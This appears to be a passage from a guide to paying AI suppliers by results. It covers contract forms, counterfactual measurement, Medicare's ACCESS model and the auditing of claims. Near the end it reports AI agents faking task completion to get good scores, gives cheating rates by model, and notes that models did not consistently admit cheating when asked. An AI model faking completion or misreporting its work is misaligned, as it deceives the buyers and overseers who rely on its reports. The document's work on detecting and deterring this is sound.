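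A bonus also rewards gambling. Suppose the agent is on course for 550 resolutions, which gives it less than one chance in a thousand of reaching 600. The supplier could switch to an untested set of instructions that is equally likely to produce about 450 or 650. The average stays at about 550, but the expected bonus rises from under a dollar to about $360. Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2018), in *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent*, prove that a linear contract gives the buyer the highest profit when the party being paid can add such risk at no cost, is indifferent to risk and cannot receive a negative payment. Palomino and Prat (2002), in *Risk Taking and Optimal Contracts for Money Managers*, study fund managers, who also control how much risk they take, and in their model the best contract is instead a fixed bonus above a threshold. A buyer would need to know which risks its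 supplier can take, and at what cost, before relying on such a bonus.

Paying a fee for each result above a *threshold* is less extreme, but it gives little incentive to a supplier that expects to fall well short. *Does improved information improve incentives?* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2017) shows that better measurement can weaken that incentive further. Suppose the threshold is 600 results a month, the agent averages 550, and each result above the threshold earns $5. If the buyer estimates the monthly total from a small sample, with a standard deviation of 50, the supplier has a 16% chance of passing the threshold, so an extra result is worth about 80 cents to it. If the buyer counts every case, the standard deviation falls to about 16 and an extra result is worth less than a cent. A buyer that improves its metric should therefore check that the supplier still has a realistic chance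 of passing the threshold.

*Caps* protect the buyer's budget and limit how much a supplier can earn from a loophole, but a supplier that has reached the cap has no financial reason to keep improving. Paying a lower rate for results above a threshold is usually a better compromise than paying nothing for them.

*Holdbacks* reward results that last until the buyer releases the money. They protect the buyer poorly when false results cost the supplier little to produce. If the retailer holds back a quarter of each $1.20 fee for 14 days, a supplier that ends a conversation early still keeps 90 cents, even if the retailer catches every case. To deter this, the retailer would have to hold back nearly the whole fee or add a penalty. A holdback also gives the buyer a reason to dispute good results.

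*Liability for defects* makes the supplier care about harm that exceeds its fee. In the earlier example, the supplier earned $5 per decision, while the AI system's rare $200,000 errors did an average of $20 of harm per decision. A supplier that has to pay for the harm will spend up to $10 per decision to halve the error rate, and it will not accept the work for $5. If the buyer discovers only half of the errors, it has to charge twice the damage for each one it finds to create the same incentive. The supplier can respond by hiding errors or refusing risky cases. If a small company may be unable to pay $200,000, the contract should require insurance.

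### Why simple shares hold up well

A buyer that knew everything the supplier could do could often do better than a linear fee. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives an example in which the result is worth 0, 1 or 7 to the buyer. The supplier can do nothing, make a moderate effort at a cost of 1, or make a large effort at a cost of 2. Moderate effort produces the result worth 7 half the time, and large effort produces it five times in six. The rest of the time, both produce the result worth 1. The best contract pays 3 for a result worth 7 and nothing otherwise, which leaves the buyer with 3.5 on average, compared with 3 under the best linear contract.

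But the bonus is the better contract only if the buyer has listed everything the supplier could do. Suppose the supplier also knows a free trick that produces a result worth 7 one time in five and worth nothing the rest of the time. Under the bonus, the supplier earns 0.6 from the trick and 0.5 from honest work, so it uses the trick and the buyer's profit falls from 3.5 to 0.8. Under a contract that pays half the value, the supplier earns 1 from honest work and only 0.7 from the trick, so it works honestly and the buyer still makes a profit of 3.

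Gabriel Carroll, an economist, turned this into a general argument in 2015. Suppose the buyer knows one thing the supplier can do, which produces an average value of *R* at a cost of *c*. Under a contract that pays a share α of the value, the supplier can be sure of α*R* − *c*. It will choose something else only if that earns it at least as much, so its fee, α times the value it produces, can never average less than α*R* − *c*. The buyer keeps the other 1 − α of the value, which is therefore at least

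(1 − α)(*R* − *c*/α).

The guarantee holds whatever else the supplier can do, and it is largest when α = √(*c*/*R*). Dütting and colleagues report that Carroll proved that no contract gives a better guarantee than the best linear one.

Suppose each solved conversation saves the retailer $6 of staff time, and the agent can solve 60% of conversations at a cost of 40 cents per conversation handled. Then *R* is $3.60, *c* is $0.40 and the best share is one third, or $2 per solved case. The retailer keeps $2.40 per conversation if the supplier behaves as expected and is guaranteed at least $1.60. At the earlier price of $1.20 per resolution, a share of one fifth, it keeps $2.88 if the supplier behaves as expected, but the guarantee drops to $1.28 because a lower fee leaves the supplier with less to lose by doing something cheaper.

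The theorem assumes that both sides care only about average profit, that the supplier never has to pay the buyer, and that the buyer judges a contract by its worst case. It also assumes the fee is a share of the real value. If the fee is a share of a metric instead, the argument guarantees only that the metric will be high. Linear payment therefore protects a buyer from unforeseen tricks, as long as they can't raise the metric without raising the value.

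Linear contracts are also easier to adjust by trial and error. Dütting and colleagues explain that setting the share slightly too high loses the buyer only a little, but setting it slightly too low may cause the supplier to switch to a much worse way of working. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) find such a switching point for AI suppliers that secretly choose both the model and how many tokens to spend. Suppose a cheap model costs 5 cents per case and solves half of them, while a strong one costs 25 cents per case and solves 70%. At any fee below $1 per success, the supplier earns more with the cheap model. Sreenivas and Larson based the costs and abilities in their analysis on the results of open-weight language models on two benchmarks. In simulations, learning algorithms playing buyer and supplier settled close to the predicted contract.

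### Paying for a second look

Checking every answer thoroughly can cost more than the answers are worth. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies contracts in which the buyer makes a cheap check first and then decides whether to pay for a careful one. The contract states in advance which first results lead to a careful check and how much the buyer pays for each final result.

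The researchers tested the idea on published data from AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts with judgments of how well models answered them. The supplier could use any of three older OpenAI models without telling the buyer. The cheap check was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters. In the careful check, a person compared the answer with a reference answer from GPT-4 Turbo. They assumed that an answer better than the reference was worth $2.

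Under the best contract, the buyer inspects only short answers, paying $0.47 for a short answer that beats the reference and $0.03 for any long one. These payments make it worthwhile for the supplier to use GPT-4o, the most expensive of the three models. The buyer keeps $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the best contract without the choice of which answers to inspect. The supplier was simulated, and it could choose a model but could not tailor its answers to the check. A real supplier could avoid inspection and still collect $0.03 by padding a bad answer past 250 characters.

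A second experiment used SWE-bench results for six OpenAI models. The buyer ran two coding tasks first and could then run eight more. When the extra tasks were cheap to run, the best policy was to run them after two successes. When they cost more, the best policy was to run them after two failures, and when they cost more still, it was never to run them. The policy changes because the buyer can use cheap checks to confirm good work before a large payment, but has to save expensive ones for rarer cases.

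Saig and colleagues also show that, in theory, a buyer using random inspections can give the supplier the right incentive at almost no inspection cost by inspecting one answer in a million and promising an enormous payment if it is good, but no real supplier would accept this. One solution is a rule that inspection can only reduce the payment, which suits software because a closer look tends to reveal bugs. Finding the best contract is also computationally intractable in general, but manageable when the supplier has only a few models or when the two checks are independent.

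### Contracts the buyer can leave

Many AI services let the customer cancel at any time. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that this can remove the incentives in ordinary contracts. If a buyer needs one hard problem solved and will leave after the first success, the supplier gets one fee whichever model it uses, so it prefers the model with the lower cost per success. In data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 61% of a set of coding tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 50%, but Opus cost about 3.4 times as much overall and about 2.8 times as much per success. A bonus for a perfect record also fails if the buyer leaves after the first failure, because the supplier then never earns it.

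Velasevic and colleagues propose a single payment, made when the buyer leaves and based on the whole record. The buyer calculates how likely the record would be with the promised model and with the cheap one, and pays if it would be at least as likely with the promised model. They prove that, among contracts that work no matter when the buyer leaves, this one has the smallest maximum payment.

With the two Claude models, each success multiplies the ratio by 0.50/0.61 ≈ 0.82, and each failure multiplies it by 0.50/0.39 ≈ 1.28. After 20 tasks, the supplier is paid if it has at least 12 successes, because 12 give a ratio of 0.67 and 11 give 1.05. An honest supplier would be paid 63% of the time, and one that used the cheap model 25% of the time. Using the better model therefore raises the chance of payment by 38 percentage points, so the payment has to be at least 2.6 times the extra cost of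 using that model for 20 tasks. It has to be larger still to allow for every possible exit date.

A more lenient buyer can refuse to pay only when the record is more than 20 times as likely with the cheap model as with the promised one. An honest supplier then loses its fee at most 5% of the time, no matter when the buyer leaves, but the payment has to be larger. A buyer that doesn't know how the models perform can instead keep a running score that rises when quality falls below a promised level.

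These results come from proofs and calculations on synthetic and benchmark data. A contract designed to deter the use of one cheap model may not deter the use of another, although in the leaderboard data a contract for Claude Sonnet 4.5 deterred the use of every other Claude model listed. The theory also assumes that the buyer can dictate terms. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen warn that if a few companies come to dominate the AI market, only large customers will be able to negotiate payment by results.

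### OutcomeShare and token billing

*From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares token billing with a contract called OutcomeShare, which divides the value of correct work between the AI provider, the employee who supervises the AI and the firm. The employee also pays a fine, *F*, for approving defective work. The expected fine equals the damage from one defect, so *pF* = κ*V*, where *p* is the chance of detection and κ*V* is the damage.

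The "employees" were language models that supervised other models on coding and mathematics tasks. Some were told to use as many tokens as possible (token-max), and others to get a correct result cheaply (outcome-max). On software repairs, the outcome-max models used 9,400 tokens per task, compared with 21,100 for token-max, and succeeded about as often (48.2% against 48.8%). On the hardest repairs, however, they succeeded only 25.0% of the time, against 39.8% for token-max, partly because they accepted faulty work too soon.

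Xu and colleagues then calculated what each contract would pay for work of this kind.

| Per week | Token-max, billed by the token | Outcome-max, billed by the token | Outcome-max with OutcomeShare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct deliveries | 9.8 | 38.3 | 19.4 |
| Defective deliveries | 15.6 | 61.3 | 2.9 |
| AI provider's revenue | $2 | $3 | $535 |
| Firm's profit | −$5,429 | −$14,746 | $275 |
| Employee's income | $2,400 | $2,400 | $3,443 |

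Everyone is better off in the last column, but the comparison changes the employee's behavior as well as the payment. Under token billing the employee delivers everything, while under OutcomeShare the employee holds back work that seems likely to be wrong, which removes 95% of the defects and about half of the correct work. If a firm paid for tokens and could get its staff to apply the same filter for their normal salary, it would be about $1,575 a week better off than with OutcomeShare. The case for the contract therefore depends on whether employees need the bonus and the fine to be this careful.

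The simulation doesn't settle that question. The filter is a mathematical assumption about how well an employee can recognize bad work, and the firm's profit depends on assumed task values of $16 to $640. Even with those values, the margin of error for profit includes a loss. When Xu and colleagues told the simulated employees only what they would be rewarded for, without telling them how to behave, both groups solved 37.5% of tasks and the difference in efficiency was too small to distinguish from chance. The fine falls on the buyer's own employee, while the AI provider earns nothing from a defective delivery but pays for none of the damage.

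### A formula for the furniture store

Suppose the store has 5,000 delivery conversations a month and its chosen agent solves 60% of them at a computing cost of 40 cents each. The store could offer

monthly fee = $1,500 + $0.60 × *N* − *D*,

where *N* is the number of results that still meet its definition after 14 days, and *D* is the cost of any refunds the agent gave against the store's written policy. For 3,000 results and no improper refunds the supplier gets $3,300 and spends $2,000 on computing. If results fall by half it gets $2,400, so it still covers its costs but has lost more than two thirds of its margin.

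The 60-cent rate should be high enough for the supplier to profit from using a better model. If a stronger model would solve 70% of conversations but cost an extra 5 cents per conversation, the supplier would earn 6 cents more in revenue per conversation by switching. At 40 cents a result, it would earn only 4 cents more and keep the weaker model. The rate should also be lower when the metric is less reliable. If the store finds that *N* is rising while customers wait longer to reach an employee, it should lower the rate and raise the fixed payment until it has corrected the metric's definition.

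The formula has no target, so the supplier has no reason to shift results between months or take risks to reach a target. It doesn't need a cap either, because the store can never pay more than $4,500 for 5,000 conversations.

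## Measuring how much of the result the AI caused

The furniture store will pay its 60-cent fee for some sofas that were already on a van and would have arrived whatever the agent told the customer. To know what its money buys, the store has to estimate what would have happened without the agent (the counterfactual).

Suppose 3,000 of the month's 5,000 delivery conversations, or 60%, meet the definition, and 35% of all 5,000 would have ended just as well without the agent. The agent then caused a gain of 25 percentage points, or 1,250 results. The store's monthly fee of $3,300 comes to $1.10 per recorded result but $2.64 per result the agent caused. That is still less than the $6 of staff time an unsolved case costs, so the agent is worth having, though by a smaller margin than at $1.10.

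The store has to estimate the 35% from other customers or other periods, because the same customer cannot both use the agent and go without it.

### Ways to estimate the counterfactual

A *before-and-after comparison* compares results after the launch with the store's own records from before it. If a drivers' strike had held the earlier share down to 28%, the comparison would show a gain of 32 points, but seven of those points would be due to the strike ending. Companies often buy help after a bad spell, so this error tends to make the supplier's results look better than they are.

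*Matched groups* consist of customers who used the agent and similar customers who did not. The store could pair each chat with a phone call about an order of the same value, from the same region and equally late. This removes differences that appear in the records, but not others. If customers with simple questions prefer chat and those with long complaints prefer the phone, the agent gets credit for having easier cases.

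*Difference-in-differences* compares changes instead of levels. Suppose the store launches the agent only in the north. The share of good results there rises from 30% to 60%, while in the south it rises from 33% to 38% as the strike ends. The estimated effect is

(60 − 30) − (38 − 33) = 25 points.

This assumes that the north would also have gained five points without the agent. The store can check whether the two regions' results moved together in earlier months, though they might still have diverged later without the agent. The method suits programs that start in only some places, such as WISeR, in which Medicare uses AI to review treatment requests in six states.

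With a *randomized holdout group*, the store sends a random 10% of customers to its staff, as if it had never bought the agent. It counts a case as solved on the same terms as before, so an employee may reply but must not have to act on the order. Apart from chance, the two groups differ only in whether they got the agent, and the store doesn't have to list the other causes. If the shares are 60% of 4,500 customers and 35% of 500, the margin of error is

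1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40/4,500 + 0.35 × 0.65/500) ≈ 0.044,

or 4.4 points either way. The holdout costs at least $570 a month, because employees have to fix 125 cases that the agent would have solved, at $6 each, while the store saves $180 in fees. It may also understate the effect. The agent takes work off the staff, who can then help the holdout customers faster than they could have without it.

*Switching the system on and off* is useful when a buyer can't give the system to one customer and withhold it from the next. For example, AI software that plans routes for all the store's vans affects every delivery. The store can run it on randomly chosen days, but its sample size is then the number of days, not customers. If the daily share of punctual deliveries varies by about six points for other reasons, 14 days on and 14 days off give a margin of error of 1.96 × 6 × √(2/14) ≈ 4.4 points. That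 is as precise as the holdout, but the store has gone without the system for half the month. The store should also exclude the first hours after each switch, when vans are still following the old plan.

| Method | Main cost | How a supplier could bias it |
|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after | Very little if old records exist | Time the launch to follow an unusually bad month |
| Matched groups | Detailed records and an analyst's time | Steer easy cases to the agent, or choose which characteristics to match |
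| Difference-in-differences | A delayed launch in part of the business | Launch first where results are about to improve |
| Randomized holdout | No agent for some customers | Have hard cases struck out after the draw as "unsuitable" |
| Switching on and off | No system for about half the time | Put off hard cases until a day when the system is off |

The store can prevent most of the bias in the last two methods by making the random draw itself, keeping the schedule secret and counting every case according to its original assignment.

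The store could run the holdout for three months and use the estimated effect to set the rate it pays per recorded result. Running it that long cuts the margin of error to about 2.6 points. A store willing to pay $1.44 for each result the agent causes should offer 25/60 of that, or 60 cents, for each result it records. Subtracting the holdout's results from each month's bill would be a mistake. Chance alone could move the estimated effect, and so the fee, by 18% in either direction, and the supplier would gain whenever the store's own staff did badly.

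### How ACCESS pays for results

Medicare, the US public health insurance program for older and disabled people, began a much larger experiment with payment by results on July 5, 2026. Its ACCESS model pays organizations to manage patients' chronic conditions with technology such as apps, connected blood pressure cuffs and video visits. The model is voluntary and runs for ten years. CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets*, from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the agency that runs Medicare, sets these yearly maximums per patient:

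| Track | Conditions | First year | Follow-on year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early cardio-kidney-metabolic | High blood pressure, or two of: unhealthy cholesterol, excess weight, prediabetes | $360 | $180 |
| Cardio-kidney-metabolic | Diabetes, chronic kidney disease or artery disease | $420 | $210 |
| Musculoskeletal | Chronic pain | $180 | None |
| Behavioral health | Depression or anxiety | $180 | $90 |

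Medicare pays 80% of these amounts and the patient pays 20%, though participants may waive the patient's share. Medicare pays its share monthly until it has paid half, then withholds the rest until the patient's 12 months are over. A participant gets the full amount if at least half of its patients meet every required target, and a patient who meets three out of four counts as a failure.

Below that threshold, the payment shrinks in proportion. According to CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications*, a participant with a 40% success rate earns 40/50, or 80%, of the full amount. CMS never cuts the payment by more than half for a low success rate, so a rate of 5% earns as much as one of 25%, although CMS may expel participants that do so badly. It pays nothing extra for success rates above 50%. A participant can also lose up to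 a quarter of its payment if more than 10% of its patients start duplicate care elsewhere, but CMS applies only the larger of the two reductions. The threshold stays at 50% until the end of 2027. CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions* describes a threshold that then rises with each year of participation.

Most targets depend on where the patient started. For systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading), the patient has to finish below 130 mm Hg or lower it by 15, so someone who starts at 160 has to reach 145. For weight, the patient has to lose 5%, or finish with a body mass index below 30 without having gained more than 5%.

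#### Which participants use AI

CMS does not require AI, but its payment rates favor using it. Axios' *Medicare's health tech spending test* (2026) points out that upfront payments can be as low as $7.50 per patient per month, which almost guarantees heavy automation. Fierce Healthcare's *A deeper dive into the ACCESS Model* reports that Omada Health, a large digital health company, stayed out because it judged the rates too low to cover the cost of good care.

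Fierce Healthcare describes one ACCESS participant, Doctronic, as an AI doctor startup and another, Empirical Health, as an AI-native company for preventing heart disease. Pair Team's chief executive said the low rates were the right way to give everyone an AI care manager, and Story Health's medical director called the model a test of AI-enabled care at scale. Withings, which makes connected health devices, has opened a medical practice for ACCESS patients. *Withings Medical Launches AI-Backed Clinical Service for Continuous Chronic Disease Management* (Pennic, 2026) describes the practice as AI-backed.

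These are a few of the 190 organizations that CMS had accepted by early July, most of which had never served Medicare patients. Ochieng, Cubanski and Neuman (2026), in *Digital Health Tools and Technologies*, found it unclear what services each would offer, so there is no reliable figure for the share that use AI.

### Regression to the mean

Blood pressure varies from day to day. A patient who signs up after an unusually high reading will often have a lower one next time, with or without treatment. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A target set relative to the first reading rewards this drop, even if the treatment didn't cause it.

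Suppose that people's long-run blood pressure averages 140 mm Hg with a standard deviation of 15, and that one person's readings vary around their own long-run level with a standard deviation of 10. The share of the variation between readings that reflects lasting differences between people is

15² / (15² + 10²) ≈ 0.69.

A patient first measured at 160 is 20 above the average, and about 69% of that gap is likely to last. Without treatment, the next reading will average

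140 + 0.69 × 20 ≈ 154.

Individual results will vary around 154 with a standard deviation of about 13. The target of 145 is about 0.7 standard deviations lower, so the patient has about a 25% chance of meeting it with no help. The table repeats the calculation for other starting points.

| First reading | Needed to succeed | Average next reading, untreated | Chance of success, untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
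| 132 | Below 130 | 134 | 37% |
| 145 | 130 | 143 | 15% |
| 160 | 145 | 154 | 25% |
| 180 | 165 | 168 | 42% |

The request for applications gave a drop of 10 mm Hg as an example of a target. Raising it to 15 cut the chance that the patient at 160 would meet the target without treatment from 38% to 25%. The chance would fall to about 6% if participants also averaged three readings from separate days at the start and again at the end, and the daily variations were unrelated. CMS does require an average of at least three readings, but readings taken minutes apart all reflect the same day's variation.

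Requiring patients to meet more targets lowers the overall success rate. If the patient at 160 is also obese, and 15% of such patients would lose enough weight without the program, the chance of meeting both targets is about 4%, assuming the two are unrelated. A participant is therefore unlikely to reach the 50% threshold by luck alone, but some of its successes can still be due to luck. Suppose 20% of a participant's patients would have met all their targets anyway and 50% meet them in the program. Medicare's share of the $360 payment is $288, so it pays $576 per recorded success but $960 per success that the program caused.

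The behavioral health track has a similar problem. To enter the first year, a patient must score at least 10 on a questionnaire for depression or anxiety, and then has to improve by five points for depression or four for anxiety. People tend to seek help when they feel worst, and some recover without it.

### Choosing the patients and the date

Several ACCESS rules make cream-skimming harder. Relative targets give participants a reason to accept patients with very high blood pressure, and in the table above those patients are the most likely to succeed without treatment. Participants must treat every condition a patient has within the track. They can remove patients only for limited reasons, such as a move outside their service area, and patients who quit or lose touch still count in the success rate.

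CMS also rewards participants for reporting that a patient turned out to be healthy. Some people have high blood pressure only in a doctor's office. If a participant enrolls such a person based on a reported diagnosis and home readings then show normal blood pressure, the person normally has to leave the program. The participant keeps up to two months of payments if it submits those readings and otherwise loses all of them.

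Other rules could let participants raise their success rate by influencing which patients are counted. The early cardio-kidney-metabolic track pays the same $360 for a patient with high blood pressure alone as for one who is also obese and has high cholesterol and prediabetes. If a patient had an independent 70% chance of meeting the target for each condition, the first patient would meet every target 70% of the time and the second 24%. Participants may advertise directly to patients, so they can seek out simpler cases without refusing anyone. They also have 60 days to submit a patient's starting measurements, and CMS removes the patient if they do not. A participant could therefore drop someone whose first results look discouraging by not submitting them. The payment document counts patients who quit in the success rate but does not mention those removed for missing measurements.

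Participants can also choose when to measure. They may report a final blood pressure from 90 days before the end of the year until 60 days after it. For pain, depression and anxiety, the window opens 180 days before the end. An early success still counts if the patient later gets worse, although CMS will use the later readings for monitoring. The original request for applications had required final results even from patients who met their targets early, to make sure the improvement lasted.

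This resembles the American job centers' freedom to choose the day they closed a case. With the assumed figures, an untreated patient who starts at 160 has a 25% chance of meeting the target on one occasion. A participant that measures on up to three occasions and reports the first success raises the chance to about 48%. The cuffs transmit readings automatically and CMS can demand the device logs, so an audit could find the readings the participant left out. Weight is easier to misreport because patients may report it from their own scales.

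### The ACCESS control group

CMS will use a good method of measuring causation to evaluate ACCESS, but not to set payments. When a participant checks whether someone is eligible, CMS's system randomly assigns about one person in ten to a control group. They keep their normal Medicare benefits but cannot join ACCESS for 12 months. Participants cannot influence the assignment. An independent evaluation will then compare the groups' costs, use of services and health.

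A participant's payment doesn't depend on that comparison, which would be too imprecise for a small participant. With 270 patients and 30 people in the control group, and success rates of 50% and 20%, the margin of error on the difference is nearly 16 points either way. CMS could instead use the pooled results to adjust the targets or the threshold for everyone. But the draw takes place before the participant records a starting blood pressure, and Medicare's claims data show treatments but not blood pressure readings. The evaluation may therefore find that ACCESS reduced hospital stays without showing how many people in the control group would have met the 145 target.

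It will also measure the effect of the whole service, including the clinicians, the cuffs and any new drugs, which Medicare pays for separately. To isolate the effect of an AI coach, a participant would have to give a random half of its patients everything except the coach.

Past results give little basis for predicting what the evaluation will find. Axios cites estimates by the Peterson Health Technology Institute that remote monitoring for diabetes raises commercial insurers' spending by about $2,000 per user a year, while digital programs for digestive problems cut it by nearly $1,900. CMS is expanding the model before it has results. The first patients will not complete their 12 months until July 2027, but Mondaq's *CMS Expands The ACCESS Model* reports that in September 2026 CMS announced new tracks for heart failure, lung disease, addiction and smoking, starting in spring 2027.

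### Early indicators in place of slow outcomes

Lower blood pressure is valuable mainly because it prevents strokes and heart attacks, which may be years away. Evaluators can't use the ACCESS control group to measure these effects for long, because its members may join ACCESS after a year. Evaluators who want an earlier answer have to predict strokes and heart attacks from something they can measure sooner.

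*The Surrogate Index* (2019), by Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang, sets out a method for estimating a long-run effect before the final outcome is known. Analysts start with data, often old records, that contain both the early indicators and the final outcome, and use them to learn how the indicators predict the outcome. They then predict the outcome for everyone in a recent experiment that has only the early indicators so far. The difference in average predicted outcome between the treated and control groups is the estimated long-run effect.

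Suppose old records show that the five-year risk of a stroke or heart attack falls by 0.1 percentage points for each mm Hg of blood pressure and by 0.03 points for each unit of cholesterol. If an experiment finds that AI-supported care lowers blood pressure by 6 and cholesterol by 10, the predicted reduction in risk is

0.1 × 6 + 0.03 × 10 = 0.9 points.

The index is correct only if the treatment affects the final outcome entirely through the indicators. A clinic might reach the blood pressure target with an extra drug that makes some patients dizzy, and the index would miss the resulting falls. Similarly, in ACCORD, a large diabetes trial published in 2008, patients who received intensive treatment had lower blood sugar than those who received standard treatment, but more of them died.

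The relationship between the indicator and the outcome in the old records must also hold in the new setting, and paying for the indicator can break it. For example, a participant that reports only the lowest of a patient's three blood pressure readings lowers the recorded blood pressure but not the risk of a stroke.

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job training experiment in California. They could estimate the program's effect on employment over nine years from employment in the first year and a half, with standard errors 35% smaller. Heckman and colleagues found that early measures of job training were poor guides to its benefits, but those measures recorded only how trainees were doing, whereas the surrogate index compares trainees with a control group. The furniture store could use complaints and repeat contacts in the first month to predict whether the agent makes customers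 more likely to buy again next year, but only if it has kept a holdout group.

### Three trials of AI tutors

Even a well-run experiment measures an effect in only one setting. Three randomized trials of AI tutors reported conflicting results in 2026.

| Trial | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, June 2026 | Eight weeks of teacher-led use in Sierra Leone | Math scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations |
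| Oreopoulos and Low, August 2026 | Khan Academy with an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools | Small gains, similar to those from Khan Academy without the tutor |
| Liu and colleagues, October 2026 | Courses taught by 30 instructors at a US university | Final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations |

The Sierra Leone gain would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. It amounts to more than a year of typical progress, and the stronger students gained most. Google DeepMind tested its own company's product, but the random assignment makes the result hard to dismiss. The university loss would move a student from the middle of the class down to about the 36th percentile.

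The trials differed in the tutor, the students, the subject and the measure of success, so they can't show which difference mattered. The teacher's role is one plausible explanation. Teachers led the sessions in Sierra Leone, while students in Tennessee seldom used the tutor. At the university, some students may have let the tutor do work they would otherwise have learned from. A Tennessee school that bought a tutor because of the Sierra Leone result would have had no good reason to expect the same gain.

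Suppliers often report use, such as log-ins or minutes per student, because they can count it immediately. In Tennessee, these figures would have been a useful warning that students were ignoring the tutor, but at the university they could not have shown that access lowered grades. Comparing heavy users with everyone else would make the tutor look more effective than it was if more diligent students used it more, since they would have done better anyway.

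A supplier may also quote the effect on students who used the tutor. Analysts estimate this by dividing the average effect of offering the tutor by the share of students who used it, assuming the offer does nothing for the rest. If offering a tutor raises the average score by 0.02 standard deviations and 10% of students use it, the estimated gain among users is 0.20 standard deviations. A school that pays for every student should judge the price by the average effect of 0.02.

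A school district can find out what an AI tutor does for its own students by giving it to a random half of its classes in the fall and the other half in the spring. At the end of the fall term, all the students should take the same test without using the tutor.

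## Checking claims and noticing drift

Once the agent is running, the supplier bills the furniture store for results that nobody at the store saw. The store's definition of a result relies on order records, but false claims can still get through. An employee may rescue a delivery without logging it, or a customer may call back from a number the store can't match to the order. At 60 cents a claim, the store can't afford to investigate all 3,000 claims a month. It has to check some of them and make false claims expensive for the supplier.

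### How large a penalty to charge

Let *g* be what a false claim earns the supplier and *p* the chance that the buyer catches it. If the supplier has to return the fee for a caught claim and also pay a penalty *F*, a false claim earns on average

(1 − *p*)*g* − *pF*.

The supplier loses money on false claims only if

*F* > *g*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

For a fee of $0.99 and a 5% chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed $0.99 × 0.95/0.05 = $18.81 to make false claims unprofitable. At a 1% chance it has to exceed $98.01, and at 50% only $0.99. Making the supplier repay the fee (a clawback) is never enough by itself, because the supplier keeps the fee for every false claim the buyer misses.

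The chance of catching a false claim is the share of claims the buyer checks times the chance that a check exposes a false one. If reviewers recognize 80% of the false claims they see, they have to check 6.25% of all claims to have a 5% chance of catching any given false one.

The contract can get the same effect by deducting the sample's false-claim rate from the whole invoice. A supplier may find this easier to accept than a fine of 19 times the fee, which can seem out of proportion to an honest mistake. If the buyer checks a random 5% of claims, each false one it finds represents about 20 on the invoice. Taking back 20 fees costs the supplier $19.80, the same as refunding one $0.99 fee and paying an $18.81 fine. At this level the supplier only breaks even on false claims, so a buyer that wants the supplier to spend money on preventing them should deduct more, perhaps one and a half times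 the rate.

The buyer should draw the sample itself, at random, after the invoice arrives. Su (2026) writes in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* that an audit the AI agent can predict is equivalent to no audit.

### How many claims to check

If half of all claims were false, the margin of error for a random sample of 400 would be

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/400) ≈ 0.049,

or about five percentage points either way. That is the worst case. If 10% are false, the margin is about three points. The total number of claims hardly matters, so a company with a million claims can use the same sample size as the store.

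The store might check 400 of its 9,000 claims each quarter. At four minutes per claim, the checks take 27 hours and cost $800, or about 15% of the $5,400 that the store pays for all 9,000. If 40 of the 400 are false, the store estimates that 10% of all the claims are false and deducts 900 results, worth $540. The audit costs more than it recovers, but without it the supplier would have no financial reason to keep the rate as low as 10%.

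Checking agents' claims can leave a buyer with more value after paying bonuses, even if it looks wasteful on cost alone. In Su's simulation of agents that earn bonuses, removing the checks raised the value produced per unit of operating cost by 14% but lowered the value left after paying the bonuses by 8.7%. The percentages depend on Su's assumptions about how often an agent makes false claims.

The store can also investigate suspicious-looking claims, such as conversations that ended after one message. It should keep these out of the 400, because they would make the overall rate look worse than it is.

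### Agents that fake completion

A claim can be false even if everyone at the supplier is honest, because the AI agent may report work it hasn't done. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published figures on how often models cheat, meaning that they get a good score without really doing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives these rates across 25 scenarios:

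| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places, while open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst.

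The rate depends heavily on the test, so a buyer can't treat these figures as the share of its invoices that will be false. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found rates from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models. In a small experiment by Su, two models falsely claimed success in at most 1.7% of runs, but the tasks were short and a program checked every answer.

Even a low rate of cheating matters when agents handle many cases. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day in ordinary work. If the agent had such an opportunity in one in ten of the store's 3,000 claims, a cheating rate of 4.1% would produce about 12 faked results a month, and a rate of 62.8% about 188. A supplier that changed models to save money could multiply the false claims without intending to.

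Asking the agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested for cheating attempted it at least some of the time. The models did not consistently admit this when asked, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. A contract should therefore never accept the agent's own message as proof that a task is complete.

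*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) checked several ways of detecting cheating on programming tasks against human review. A separate AI judge was highly effective in clear cases, but unclear cases still need a person. Adding hidden tests improved detection very little.

### Several checks at once

A buyer can also run several cheap checks on every claim. For the furniture store, these might be the delivery company's scan, a search for later phone calls and a short customer survey. Su derives a bound on what gets past them. If there are *K* independent checks and each catches a false claim with probability *s*, a false claim has to escape all of them to earn money, so at most

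(1 − *s*)^*K*

of false claims remain profitable. Three checks that each catch half of them leave 12.5%, and five leave about 3%.

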